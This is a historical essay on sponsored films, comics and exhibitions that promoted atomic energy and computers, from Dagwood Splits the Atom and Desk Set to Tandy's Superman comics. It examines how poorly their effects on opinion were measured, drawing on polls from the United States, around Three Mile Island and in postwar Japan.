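Companies were using cartoons to make the atom seem friendly well before Eisenhower's speech. In 1948 General Electric commissioned a 16-page comic, *Adventures Inside the Atom*. The National Archives hold a copy among the records of the Atomic Energy Commission, which shows that the agency had the comic but not that it ordered it.

The best known of these comics is *Dagwood Splits the Atom* (1949), starring the hapless husband from the newspaper strip *Blondie*. Gizmodo credits the government with the idea, but Johnson (2012) writes in *Ask the Archivist*, an article on the website of the strip's syndicate, King Features, that General Leslie Groves took the idea to Joe Musial, the head of the syndicate's educational division. Groves had directed the wartime project to build the bomb but had retired by then. Musial first drew panels for a 1948 exhibition in New York,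 then turned them into the comic. The syndicate's owner, the Hearst Corporation, gave copies to schools as a public service, which also exposed a great many children to its characters.

In the story, Mandrake the Magician gives a public lecture on the atom and shrinks Dagwood's family so they can look around inside one. A scientific explanation runs below the pictures. According to Science History Institute's *Dagwood Splits the Atom* (1949), the comic has 36 colour pages, ending in a multiple-choice quiz, and a toy company included it in its atomic laboratory kit. The comic is a borderline case of persuasive fiction, since the magic is mostly a way to introduce a physics lesson. Johnson gives no print run, and the evidence that people liked the comic is a compliment from a New York congressman. In May 1951 another New York exhibition, already titled "Atoms for Peace", displayed Musial's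 panels.

General Electric also paid for *A Is for Atom*, a 15-minute cartoon that reached cinemas in January 1953. In the transcript in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *A Is for Atom*, the narrator admits that the shadow of the bomb has fallen across everyone's life, then presents the atom as "a giant of limitless power at man's command". Disney used a very similar image, the genie, four years later. General Electric had shown its version to millions of people before the government's campaign began.

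General Dynamics had its own comic, *The Atomic Revolution* (1957), whose promises included a domed mining city in Antarctica. According to *Part 3*, Hopkins ordered 500,000 copies for $50,000 from M. Philip Copp, a publisher who specialised in comics for companies and government departments. A former aide to a chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote the basic text. The blogger thinks the comic's future matches that of Disney's film almost frame for frame and wonders whether both belonged to one media strategy. The shared strategy is a guess, though General Dynamics did back both works.

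### What sponsors counted as success

*A Is for Atom* has the most exact audience figures from the period. Business Screen Magazine (1955) reported that 7 million people had seen it by the end of 1954. Business Screen Magazine (1957) updated the count to 7,812,223 people in cinemas and 4,888,554 elsewhere, about 12.7 million in total.

Both sets of figures come from advertisements that the film's producer, John Sutherland Productions, placed in a trade magazine for people who commissioned films. In the 1955 one, the company called the cartoon a "successful business film" because of its audience and nine prizes. The advertisements contain nothing about anyone's opinion of atomic energy. The millions of viewers don't show public demand, because the distributor supplied the film free, according to WordDisk's *A Is for Atom*, and cinema audiences had presumably come to see something else. But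 an audience that had not chosen the film would have suited a researcher, and a survey at the cinema door before and after the showing would have been useful.

In August and September 1948, the exhibition "Man and the Atom" ran at the Grand Central Palace in New York, with the Atomic Energy Commission, General Electric and Westinghouse among its backers. It was probably the show for which Musial drew the first Dagwood panels. International Disarmament Institute's *Public Events* reports that interviewers questioned visitors as they arrived and as they left, and found that those leaving felt less fear and more hope about peaceful uses of the atom. This barely reaches the second rung of the ladder, a change in attitudes. The institute warns that the survey may have been flawed. The interviews could not show whether the change lasted, and visitors who had just toured a cheerful exhibition could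 guess which answer would please. The survey also could not separate the effect of the Dagwood panels from that of the other exhibits, which included animals that had eaten radioactive sugar.

The evidence for *Our Friend the Atom* is even weaker. Nobody seems to have questioned Disney's audience before and after viewing, as researchers did in 1983 for *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Langer calls the film and the book an enormous success and quotes one delighted newspaper reporter to show how well the submarine ride worked as propaganda.

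Foley's memories are more informative. He saw the broadcast as a schoolboy, decided at once to become an atomic scientist and asked for the book for his birthday. But he was already eager rather than frightened. Two years earlier he had excitedly followed a televised bomb test in Nevada, and by then he was already dreaming about Disneyland. The film seems to have given him an ambition for a while, which was the school brochure's aim, but his memories are not evidence of how it affected his anxious neighbours.

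The people who reported success usually had something to gain from saying so. Washburn was describing his own agency's work to the president, and Sutherland wanted more commissions. A company could also get what it wanted without changing anyone's mind about the atom. Hopkins needed people to connect General Dynamics with something other than warships, and half a million comics at ten cents each may have been a cheap way to do that.

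Even a good national opinion survey would have had trouble isolating the effect of one cartoon, because the same public was also reading Laurence in the newspaper and watching nuclear tests on television.

### How historians read the campaign

Historians mostly agree that the campaign was propaganda but disagree about how much that explains. Langer thinks its purpose was to counter opposition to the military use of atomic weapons, which makes the friendly genie a cover for the bomb. Fite thinks that "propaganda" is correct but incomplete, because the film also drew on an old fascination with magic and the transformation of matter. Foley, a writer rather than a historian, denies that the book was merely propaganda and still admires it as an introduction to atomic theory. *A is for atom*, a scholarly essay on the Disney and General Electric films, connects both films to older American stories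 about founding a perfect society and describes the films as helping to manufacture a consensus. If those stories were so familiar, though, the films may have been repeating an optimism that many viewers already had.

All of these are interpretations of what the films contain and what their makers wanted. Hamblin comes closer to studying the campaign's effects by following it abroad, and thinks it "worked like magic" in some ways because it gave the United States something positive to offer when real disarmament was not happening.

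In Hamblin's most striking case, Japanese opinion moved from scepticism about atomic energy in the late 1940s to outrage over American weapons tests in 1954, and then within a year or two to support for peaceful uses. American officials took credit for a propaganda victory. But Hamblin also describes a Japanese promoter with his own plans, the newspaper owner Matsutarō Shōriki. He invited Hopkins to Japan in 1955 and gave him a reception fit for a head of state, with a thousand of Shōriki's employees chanting "Banzai!". The American slogan was useful to Shōriki, but that doesn't show that the Americans changed Japanese opinion. Japan and South Korea also took the promise of peaceful atomic energy seriously and asked for help to build reactors, but officials in Washington were unsure whether they wanted a nuclear industry in either country, and stalled.

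The Japanese nuclear industry was still making friendly cartoons in the early 1990s, when the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, a research organisation, produced a short film about Pluto-kun, a mascot who stands for plutonium. In Pink Tentacle's summary, Pluto-kun first appears disguised as a ghost, blames people's fear on misconceptions, regrets the use of plutonium in weapons and declares that he hates war. Boing Boing (2011) highlighted his claim that drinking plutonium would not kill you instantly. Disney's genie threatened to kill before he was tamed, but Pluto-kun argues that the danger was always exaggerated, so the film looks foolish to anyone who doubts him.

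The sponsor's aim is clear enough, and Global Voices (2011) adds that the film was for younger people. It also says the film was later withdrawn, but gives no reason or audience figure. In spring 2011, a few weeks after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power station, a Japanese professor posted a rare copy on YouTube, and blogs abroad shared it.

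## Sponsors' records of films and comics about computers

Sponsors of atomic films had to calm people who were afraid of being killed, while computer makers in the 1950s faced the more ordinary fear that machines would replace clerks and librarians. IBM supported a Hollywood comedy about this fear and paid for films that explained computers. Tandy, which owned the Radio Shack electronics chain, later put its computers into a Superman comic.

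### The "electronic brain"

Publicity for an earlier computer helped to create the problem. In February 1946 the US War Department showed reporters in Philadelphia a 30-ton machine called ENIAC, designed to calculate the paths of shells. According to Martin's *ENIAC* (1995), the event was meant partly to answer scientists who thought the machine a waste of money, and partly to win support for further spending on its successor. ENIAC calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, while the shell itself took 30 seconds to reach its target. Newspapers called the machine a "magic brain", a "man-made robot brain" and a "mathematical Frankenstein".

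Martin collected 48 newspaper and journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and concluded from their headlines that the press shaped the public's idea of computers for decades. Headlines are good evidence of what newspapers told people, but they don't show whether people believed it. After the London *Times* called ENIAC an electronic brain, it printed a letter from the physicist D. R. Hartree saying that the term was misleading, but the British press went on using such terms.

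Martin writes that IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights for the Mark I, a wartime calculating machine, to make it look futuristic. But Watson also wanted IBM to call one of its first machines a "calculator" rather than a "computer". Until then a "computer" had been a person who did calculations for a living, and Mangrum (2025), in *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, cites historians who say Watson worried that the word would make people think of unemployment.

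The historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases about the fear of computers in IBM's corporate archives. In Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, an account of his research, he traces the fear to many small causes. For example, before a company bought a computer, efficiency experts usually asked employees to explain the dullest parts of their jobs. Managers promised that nobody would be fired, and employees didn't believe them. The industry eventually ran a full public relations campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the idea that computers destroyed jobs.

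The managers' promise was roughly true in a narrow sense. Yood cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study in which 20 companies that had installed a large computer laid off nine of the 2,800 employees affected, or about 0.3%. But Yood thinks the figure is misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant, which let them cut jobs without dismissing anyone.

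### *Desk Set*

William Marchant's *The Desk Set*, a comedy about a computer and four women who answer factual questions for a broadcasting company, opened on Broadway in October 1955. Twentieth Century-Fox released a film version in May 1957, with Katharine Hepburn as Bunny Watson, the head of the research department, and Spencer Tracy as Richard Sumner, an engineer and efficiency expert.

Sumner arrives without saying why and begins studying how the women work. They learn that he invented an "electronic brain" called EMERAC, or Emmy, and that half the payroll department lost their jobs after the company installed one there. After Emmy arrives, the women find pink dismissal slips in their pay envelopes. They start packing and stop answering the telephone. The machine's humourless attendant tries to cope alone, but she asks Emmy about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and the machine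 malfunctions.

Then Sumner gets a pink slip too, although he isn't on the payroll. The payroll computer has issued them to everyone in the building by mistake. He explains that Emmy was only meant to help the researchers. Management had kept the plan secret because of a coming merger. He teaches Bunny to use the machine and proposes to her through it.

Most of the plot treats the fear seriously, which is unusual for a film with a computer company's name in the credits. The women who are afraid are clever and likeable, and they have good reasons for their fear. The machine then proves incapable of replacing them, and the dismissals turn out to be a clerical error. USC's *Desk Set (1957)*, an essay on the film, describes it as acknowledging anxieties about computers and then disarming them.

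However, Ensmenger (2010) points out in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* that the payroll workers have no Bunny Watson to defend them. TCM's full synopsis of *Desk Set* includes their dismissal but doesn't suggest that they got their jobs back. An ordinary clerk in the audience could reasonably conclude that the film's reassurance applied to Watson, Katharine Hepburn's character, but not to clerks. The reassurance also comes from an efficiency expert who has been keeping secrets, and Yood says real employees refused to believe the same promise.

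### What IBM did for the film

Ensmenger describes IBM as a part-sponsor of *Desk Set*. The film opens in an IBM showroom, and its credits, which look as if an IBM machine had printed them, thank the company for its help. IBM supplied equipment, operators and training. Ensmenger connects this support to the company's efforts since the early 1950s to persuade the public that computers would not take over.

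Van Gardner, a technician, recalls in *Encounter With Two Movie Stars* that Fox rented two tape drives from IBM at $550 a month each. IBM sent the drives straight from the studio to the aircraft maker Lockheed, where Gardner had to get one of them working again. Fox had covered the steel with a milky lacquer to stop reflections. It had no computer to run the drives, so it loaded them with empty reels, which kept turning because there was no tape to find and wore out the clutch. Gardner's account and the account of free help could both be right, since IBM could have charged for the drives and given the rest of its help free. If it did charge rent, IBM was doing business with the studio as well as sponsoring it.

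These accounts also don't show that IBM approved the script. The story already existed as a play, in which Bunny and the engineer have only brief and rather hostile dealings. TCM says that the screenwriters, Phoebe and Henry Ephron, enlarged his part and added the romance to suit Tracy and Hepburn, who had already made seven films together. That explains the biggest change to the story more simply than IBM's influence would. The romance also makes the man who brings the computer lovable, which must have pleased IBM. According to TCM, the film's computer was modelled on ENIAC and UNIVAC (released in 1951), neither of which was an IBM machine.

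*Desk Set* barely qualifies as persuasive fiction. The studio wanted a romantic comedy, and a historian inferred IBM's aim from the rest of its publicity. The inference is good, but a letter from IBM about the script would be much stronger evidence.

### What *Desk Set* achieved

Ensmenger calls the film "an unalloyed triumph" of public relations for IBM. This judgement is based mainly on the film's favourable portrayal of the computer and on a reviewer's comment that automation was "plainly no menace to Kate". *The New Yorker*'s critic found the film a bore. Neither review covers how typists felt after seeing the film, and Ensmenger gives no audience figures.

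Malone (2002), in *Imagining Information Retrieval in the Library*, argues that the film accurately reflected how ordinary people already saw computers, and that many of them found it laughable that a machine could hold a whole library. If so, the jokes about Emmy confirmed their existing opinion rather than changing it. People who laughed at the machine in the cinema may still have worried about computers at work.

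The number of computers installed in the United States rose from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970, but this growth is weak evidence that IBM's publicity worked. Companies bought computers to save money or manage better, and clerks' feelings had little to do with the decision. Ensmenger finds that most of the resistance inside companies came from managers, whose own work the new systems often affected most directly, and a film about librarians did not address them. The one opinion survey Ensmenger mentions found that in 1968 only half of corporate computer users were convinced that their investment had paid off, which is a separate question from how clerks felt about computers.

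### The Eames films

IBM had much more say over the films it ordered from the designers Charles and Ray Eames. *The Information Machine* (1957), made for IBM's pavilion at the 1958 World's Fair in Brussels, was their office's first fully animated film. WorldCat's catalogue entry, *The information machine*, describes it as an amusing history, from primitive man to computers simulating events, that also explains how a computer works and how it can serve people. According to the Eames Foundation's *The Information Machine*, the film has not dated much because it deals mostly in general principles.

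The film has no character like Bunny Watson in *Desk Set*, and no one in it receives a dismissal notice. It counters the idea that computers are mysterious by presenting them as the latest in a long line of human tools. Like *Dagwood Splits the Atom*, it is a borderline case of persuasive fiction.

In *1957–1964 Exchange*, the architectural writer Eric Schuldenfrei argues that the Eameses' work in 1957 changed IBM's publicity. Until then the company had tied its image closely to its products. Now it presented data processors as tools for problems that had grown too large and complicated to calculate in other ways. For the 1964 World's Fair in New York, the Eameses made *Think*, which was shown on many screens at once and named after IBM's old slogan. Schuldenfrei says it carried the company's internal message to an international audience, which suggests that the designers had changed how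 IBM talked about computers without becoming independent of the company.

The clearest statement of IBM's aim comes from Dag Spicer, a curator at the Computer History Museum, in a history of the 1964 pavilion published by IBM. He says the company wanted to sell more machines, but that events like the fair were also "a longer term bet" that people who encountered computers in a festive setting would stop thinking of them as mysterious and possibly dangerous. This second aim, to change attitudes, is separate from sales and fits what the Eameses made. But Spicer is interpreting IBM's motives decades later, and IBM had good reason to publish such a flattering account.

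There is good evidence that the films reached many people. IBM's pavilion was the second most popular at the New York fair, after General Motors' Futurama, though visitors also came for the building and the other exhibits. *The Information Machine* won awards at festivals in Edinburgh and Melbourne, and after its showing in Brussels an educational division of Encyclopaedia Britannica distributed it in the United States.

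The Computer History Museum's *IBM and the Transformation of Corporate Design* goes further. It credits IBM's whole design programme with a "massive impact" on how Americans saw mathematics, science and computing, and says the surviving artefacts trace this impact. Posters, films and buildings can show how much effort IBM made, but tracing the impact would have required interviews with visitors, like those at the 1948 atomic exhibition in New York.

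### Superman and the TRS-80

In July 1980, DC Comics produced *The Computers That Saved Metropolis!* for Radio Shack, which sold the TRS-80, a computer small enough to sit on a school desk.

io9's *That stupid time Superman shilled computers for Radio Shack* gives a mocking but detailed summary. Superman visits a class of eleven- and twelve-year-olds, lectures them on vacuum tubes and recommends the $499 TRS-80 with great enthusiasm. A villain called Major Disaster then weakens him with kryptonite and disables every computer in Metropolis except the two TRS-80s in the classroom. Two pupils, Alec and Shanna, use those to help Superman prevent a plane crash, a flood and a nuclear leak. Afterwards they praise the computers on television. The Stop Button's *Legion of Super-Heroes (1980) #265* (2023) describes the comic as a combination of an advertisement, a school history lesson and a Superman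 adventure.

Tandy's aims were both educational and commercial. A collectors' site, Radio Shack Catalogs' *The Science Fair*, says the comics were meant to make pupils computer literate, and that sending them out put Radio Shack in touch with schools that might later buy computers and software. It describes the readers of a related series as the "consumers of tomorrow".

The credits show that a Tandy employee helped produce the comics the company sponsored. William M. Palmer edited Tandy's employee magazine, which announced a new Superman comic in Radio Shack's *Intercom, Volume 15, Number 11, May 1982* (1982). CLZ's library record, *The Computer Masters Of Metropolis*, lists Palmer and Julius Schwartz as editors of that year's comic. The series later moved to another publisher, Archie. Reed's *The TRS-80 Computer Whiz Kids* lists Palmer as editorial director of the 1984 and 1985 issues and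 writer of the next three, so by 1986 an employee of the sponsor was writing the stories.

The credits may exaggerate Palmer's role as editorial director, however. Paul Kupperberg, who wrote the 1985 issue, remembers him as "some Tandy exec in a brown suit and cowboy boots" and says that Archie's Victor Gorelick did the real editing. Kupperberg also gets Palmer's name wrong, which suggests that the two men did not work closely together. The plots are clearer evidence that the comics were paid advertising, as when a villain can switch off every computer in the city except one brand.

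Tandy's figures on reach are better than any that survive for *Desk Set*. Radio Shack Catalogs, a collectors' site, says the company sent a sample of the first issue to 217,000 American teachers, with a card for ordering more free copies. Reed adds that any teacher who wrote in on school letterhead could get a packet of fifty. Another million copies were bound into ordinary comics sold on newsstands. The site gives no source for these numbers, which probably come from the company, and they count copies distributed, not copies read.

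The order cards would have shown how many teachers wanted the comic after seeing it, and Tandy could have compared computer sales in schools that did and did not order it. That comparison would have overstated the comic's effect, because enthusiastic teachers were more likely to order it, but neither Reed nor the collectors' site reports one. The site reports that elementary school teachers found Radio Shack's comics motivating, but not how many teachers or who asked them.

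The series ran to eleven issues and ended in 1992. Tandy gave the comics away for twelve years, so it was presumably satisfied with them, though it may have valued the goodwill of teachers regardless of what pupils thought. By 1985 the stories showed computers helping children say no to drugs, and later issues dealt with fitness and the environment. These subjects appeal to schools but have little to do with anyone's opinion of computers.

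### Which approach worked better

Neither IBM nor Tandy appears to have published any measure of whether these works changed attitudes, such as a survey of *Desk Set*'s audience before and after the film, interviews from the fairs or a test of the pupils who read the comic. The companies may have made private studies, and IBM kept files on press coverage of computers. But the public record contains only the lowest level of evidence, namely crowds, prizes and copies distributed.

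*Desk Set* addressed a worry that many of its viewers already had, that computers would take jobs. The Eames films dealt with the strangeness of computers and did not discuss jobs. The Superman comic mostly praised a product, but Alec and Shanna are ordinary pupils who can work the machine, and that might have encouraged children who thought computers were only for geniuses. It is unclear whether many children thought so in 1980.

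A story that addresses the audience's real fear will probably persuade better than one that ignores it. People who expect to lose their jobs can tell when an advertisement leaves this out. But addressing the fear could also introduce it to people who didn't have it. Some people who saw *Desk Set* in the cinema in 1957 had perhaps never imagined a computer dismissing anybody, and the film showed them one that fired everyone in a building. They may have remembered that rather than the happy ending.

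The historical record can't settle this, because the cases differ in too many other ways. *Desk Set* had two film stars and an audience of adults who would never own such a machine, while the comic had a captive audience of schoolchildren whose parents could buy the computer. Even if both sponsors had left perfect surveys, a larger change among Tandy's readers could have come from their age, the falling price of computers or Superman's presence in the comic.

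IBM was well placed to test how the films affected clerks' attitudes toward computers. Its customers were installing the machines a few offices at a time, and many of the clerks were nervous. IBM could have shown *Desk Set* in half of the offices expecting a computer and *The Information Machine* in the other half. It could have asked both groups of clerks the same questions before the films and again some months after the computer arrived.

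## Opinion polls on nuclear power, computers and robots

Sponsors seldom surveyed their own audiences, but polling firms were asking Americans about nuclear power by 1960, and a study of North American attitudes to computers appeared in 1970. Such polls can at least show whether opinion changed when a campaign should have changed it. But even unchanged opinion is hard to interpret, because a successful campaign might have offset the effect of bad news.

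### American opinion on nuclear power

The atomic films predate the national polls covered by *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978), a review of more than 100 surveys for the US Department of Energy. Its earliest national figures come from a survey the Sindlinger Company carried out in 1960, seven years after General Electric's *A Is for Atom* and three years after Disney's programme.

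In the 1960 survey, just over half of those who favoured nuclear power gave cheaper electricity as a reason. Only 10% to 20% mentioned its peaceful purposes, and a similar share said it would conserve other resources. This is only weak evidence that Disney's film did not persuade many people. If it had, more of them might have repeated its arguments about peace and dwindling supplies of coal and oil, but people can warm to a technology because of a story and then give an interviewer a practical reason.

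The reasons people gave for supporting nuclear power later changed with the news. In 1973, when concern about the environment was growing, supporters most often said that nuclear power was clean. After the Arab oil embargo began later that year, their most common reason was that the country needed more power. The embargo probably did more than Disney to spread the argument about running out of fuel.

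The polling record for the 1970s is much better. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, gathered about 230 surveys and put most trust in questions that the same firm had asked repeatedly. Cambridge Reports asked, "Do you favor or oppose the construction of more nuclear power plants?" Harris asked almost the same question. The question in a third series was whether a nuclear plant in the respondent's own area would be all right. The accident in the table is the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979.

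| Question | When | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| More plants (Cambridge) | 1975 to early 1979, average | 51% | 30% |
| | March 1979, before the accident | 50% | 32% |
| | Two months after the accident | 39% | 44% |
| | After the accident to June 1981, average | 45% | 40% |
| More plants (Harris) | Before the accident, average | 57% | 26% |
| | After the accident, average | 49% | 42% |
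| A plant in this area | 1971 | 57% | 25% |
| | 1975 | 55% | 32% |
| | 1978 | 43% | 41% |
| | 1980 | 28% | 63% |

Before the Three Mile Island accident, support for building more plants somewhere in the country showed no significant trend, while support for building one nearby was already falling. Someone could therefore argue that a film had failed or worked by choosing which question to cite. The choice of dates also matters. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in an earlier Harris poll and by two to one in October 1978, but Rankin and colleagues fitted a line through all the Harris polls from those years and found no reliable trend.

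The local question also shows how an earlier trend can make the effect of a dramatic event look larger than it was. Support for a local plant fell by 12 points between 1975 and 1978, or 4 points a year. At that rate it would have fallen by another 7 points or so by the middle of 1980, to about 36%. The 1980 poll found 28%, so roughly half of the 15-point fall after 1978 could be a continuation of the earlier trend. This estimate is shaky because the pollsters changed the format of the question after 1977 and different firms did the interviewing.

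It is also easy to find a plausible cause for a change in opinion that never happened. Harris's poll of April 1976 was out of line with the others. Cambridge polled in the same month and found nothing unusual, and Rankin and colleagues suspect that the Harris figure was a fluke of sampling. But one analyst blamed a run of bad news. Three General Electric engineers had resigned to campaign against nuclear power, a plant in Vermont had shut down over a safety flaw, and a government safety engineer had quit. If a major anti-nuclear film had come out that spring, critics would probably still be citing the poll as proof that the film changed opinion.

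Opinion has changed a great deal over longer periods. *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) reports a series that began in 1983, when Americans were about evenly divided on using nuclear energy as one source of electricity. By 2025, 72% were in favour and 28% against, and Bisconti Research (2026) puts the latest figures at 77% and 23%. This question is easier to agree with than one about building more plants, so the two series are not directly comparable. The sociologist Eugene Rosa argued a generation ago, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, that worry about climate change was improving the industry's prospects. The four decades also brought new generations of respondents and large changes in energy prices, so the shift has many possible explanations other than fiction.

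### *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller in which a California nuclear plant comes close to a meltdown, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to WITF's *Three Mile Island accident was eerily foreshadowed by a Hollywood blockbuster* (2019), more than 140,000 people left the area.

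Cambridge's figure for support then fell 11 points, from 50% to 39%. It may be impossible to say how many of those points were due to the film. Suppose the film alone would have lowered support by 1 point and the accident alone by 6. The other 4 points would have been lost only because both happened, so any division of them between the two would be arbitrary. The film and the accident could have reinforced each other, since people who had just seen the film may have found the accident more frightening, and the accident made the film seem prophetic.

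Even to estimate the separate effects of the film and the accident, a pollster would need to compare people who had encountered neither, only one, or both. Few Americans can have been unaware of the accident after 28 March, so pollsters had only 12 days to interview people who had seen the film but not heard of the accident. The March poll does not help, because interviews in the first half of the month would have been too early to detect the film's effect, and the only viewers reached in the second half would have been those who saw it soon after its release.

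In a Cambridge poll that HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites, 42% said that the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said that it made no difference. These answers are people's own explanations of their views. Someone who had left the cinema shaken and then watched the news might sincerely attribute the whole effect to the news.

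Rankin and colleagues conclude that the accident was an important cause of the change, though not the only one. That seems right, since a real evacuation with weeks of news coverage is a stronger reason to change one's mind than a thriller. They also found that women turned against nuclear power more sharply than men, and that two years later men's opinions had almost recovered but women's had not. This difference does not help to identify the cause either, because women may have worried more about radiation whether they learned about it from the news or from a film.

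Polls from abroad could in principle show the effect of the accident alone, if news of it reached a country before the film did. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* compares polls before and after the accident in five other countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. The questions and dates differed too much for fine comparisons, but if the same accident could affect countries so differently, a single film probably would too.

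Some observers rejected both explanations. Weimberg (1981), writing in the film magazine *Jump Cut*, thought it simplistic of journalists to attribute the growth of the anti-nuclear movement to Three Mile Island. The movement already existed, although its demonstrations grew from hundreds of people before 1979 to tens of thousands by that summer. The steady fall in support for local plants suggests that Weimberg was at least partly right.

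### Japan after the Lucky Dragon

Japan's move from outrage in 1954 to acceptance a few years later is the most dramatic change credited to Atoms for Peace. The outrage arose because fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, one of whom died that September. According to the historian Kuznick, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2011), 32 million people, a third of the population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs by 1955.

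The American response included an exhibition on peaceful uses of atomic energy, which opened in Tokyo on 1 November 1955. The newspaper *Yomiuri* co-sponsored it. The paper's owner, Matsutarō Shōriki, had also given Hopkins of General Dynamics his lavish welcome that year. The United States Information Agency (1955) had interviewers question visitors before and after they toured the exhibition, and its Tokyo office cabled the results home in December.

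| Visitors who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expected to benefit from atomic energy in their lifetime | 76% | 87% |
| wanted Japan to go ahead with large-scale atomic research | 76% | 85% |
| thought the United States led in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% |
| thought the United States sincerely wanted to share its knowledge | 41% | 53% |

The office called this "conclusive evidence" of outstanding success. The left-hand column shows that three-quarters of the visitors already wanted Japan to go ahead before they had seen anything, only 20 months after the Lucky Dragon incident. Visitors were not typical of the country, since 45% were students and only 6% were industrial workers. People who dread atomic energy are also less likely to queue for an exhibition about it. The biggest gain was in the reputation of the sponsor's country. As with the New York exhibition of 1948, visitors could guess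 which answers would please, and nobody seems to have surveyed them again later.

None of this measures the effect of fiction, since the exhibition consisted of models, panels, films and equipment. One of its great attractions was a pair of mechanical "magic hands" that visitors could use to pick up a brush and write the word "peace". Historians may be able to learn more about the audiences from a Japanese data archive, SSJDA, which holds the individual answers of 500 people surveyed in connection with the Osaka exhibition in April 1956, including their reasons for coming.

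National figures were less encouraging than the telegram. According to Kuznick, American officials reported that "atom hysteria was almost eliminated" by the beginning of 1956. But their own survey that April found that 60% of Japanese people thought nuclear energy would prove more of a curse than a boon to mankind. The large change came later. According to a classified American report on the campaign, the share of people who associated the word "atom" with "harmful" fell from 70% in 1956 to 30% in 1958.

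A fall of 40 points in two years is very large, and a campaign on this scale very probably contributed to it. But "atom" could make people think of a bomb, a power station or contaminated fish. By 1958 the Lucky Dragon incident was four years in the past, so the word may have become less alarming even to people whose opinion of power stations had not changed. The figures also come second-hand from a report by the government that ran the campaign.

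### Who changed Japanese minds

Several people were claiming credit for changing Japan's attitude to atomic energy before that attitude had changed. The CIA's *PODAM/Japanese Public Opinion Regarding Atomic Energy* (1955), a memorandum of 18 November from an officer in Japan, describes plans at the Associated Press for an article praising another American body, evidently the Information Agency, for the reversal. That body's local chief had said that the CIA deserved the credit, and the officer agreed. In an accompanying letter to Eisenhower, Shōriki described the visit by Hopkins that he had organised in May as a "turning point". CIA staff had translated the letter into English and typed it for him to sign. The memorandum was written five months before the survey in which 60% of Japanese people expected atomic energy to be more of a curse than a boon.

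Shōriki was useful to the campaign. He owned a television network and the *Yomiuri*, and in January 1956 he became the first chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. His lieutenant, Hidetoshi Shibata, later wrote that he had proposed using the good side of nuclear power to smash the movement against the bomb. But the political scientist Shunichi Takekawa casts doubt on how much difference the two men made. In *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power* (2012), he compared the three biggest national newspapers from 1945 to 1955 and found that all of them had favoured peaceful atomic energy from the start. The *Asahi* reported on atomic energy's promise for industry on 16 August 1945, the day after Japan's surrender. Through the late 1940s, the *Asahi* and the *Mainichi* were both larger than the *Yomiuri* and promoted atomic energy more actively in their editorials.

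After the Lucky Dragon incident, all three papers condemned the bomb tests but still hoped for atomic electricity. The *Yomiuri* printed editorials encouraging the anti-bomb movement that Shōriki wanted to weaken, so he did not fully control his own paper. American censorship during the occupation may have helped the papers' optimism spread, because it kept most reporting on Hiroshima and Nagasaki from the public until the end of the 1940s.

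Takekawa's evidence suggests that opinion may have swung less than it appears. A person could have signed a petition against the hydrogen bomb in 1954 and told an interviewer in 1958 that Japan should have power stations, without changing any opinion in between. Testing this would have required asking the same people about both subjects in both years. Editorials are also weaker evidence of public opinion than polls, and the 60% who expected a curse in 1956 evidently did not share all of their newspapers' optimism.

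The Japanese government also committed to nuclear power without waiting for public support. Parliament passed its first budget for reactor research on 4 March 1954, before anyone in Japan had heard about the Lucky Dragon, and a law on atomic energy followed in December 1955. Official commitment may have made the technology seem normal. Surveys in the 1970s found a similar shift near planned nuclear plants in Texas and Oregon, where residents became more favourable as construction became a reality, mostly because undecided people began to support the plants.

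The best evidence that the campaign changed minds comes from Hiroshima. In early 1955, when an American congressman proposed building a reactor there, the local council against atomic bombs objected and residents argued fiercely. In May 1956 the exhibition came to the city's peace museum and drew more than 100,000 people. Zwigenberg (2012), in *The Coming of a Second Sun*, thinks that many former opponents sincerely changed their minds. Ichirō Moritaki, a leading activist, had worried about radiation in 1955, and at the exhibition he still asked what would happen to the waste. In August 1956 he declared that atomic power must become a servant of human happiness, a statement he later regretted.

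Zwigenberg also gives reasons to be careful. The survivors' organisation that endorsed atomic energy in 1956 was campaigning for compensation and could not risk offending the conservative politicians who backed the technology. Hiroshima had been presenting itself as a modern city reborn from the ruins, and most Japanese people were still poor and knew that their country lacked fuel. The exhibition presented atomic energy as a solution to both problems, and it may have succeeded because people already hoped this was true.

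Fiction is hard to find in this episode. The Americans supplied Japanese radio stations with 18,000 hours of programmes on atomic subjects in the year to September 1955, according to an agency report that Japan Press Weekly cites. Some of that may have been drama, but the people who claimed credit at the time talked about the exhibition, the newspapers and the visiting experts.

The exhibition's tour would have allowed a decent experiment. It opened in Tokyo in November 1955, was due in Nagoya in January and reached Hiroshima in May. A pollster could have surveyed Hiroshima residents in April and June, and asked the same questions at the same times in a city the exhibition had yet to visit. National newspapers, radio and government policy would have affected both cities, so a larger rise in support in Hiroshima would have pointed to the exhibition and its local publicity as the cause.

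### Computers

In a study published in 1970, Robert S. Lee found that Americans' beliefs about computers fell into two independent groups. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* summarises these as seeing computers as "beneficial tools of mankind" and seeing them as "awesome thinking machines". How strongly someone held one belief did not help to predict how strongly they held the other, so pollsters should have asked about each separately. The same person could welcome the computer that booked airline seats and feel uneasy about a machine that seemed to think.

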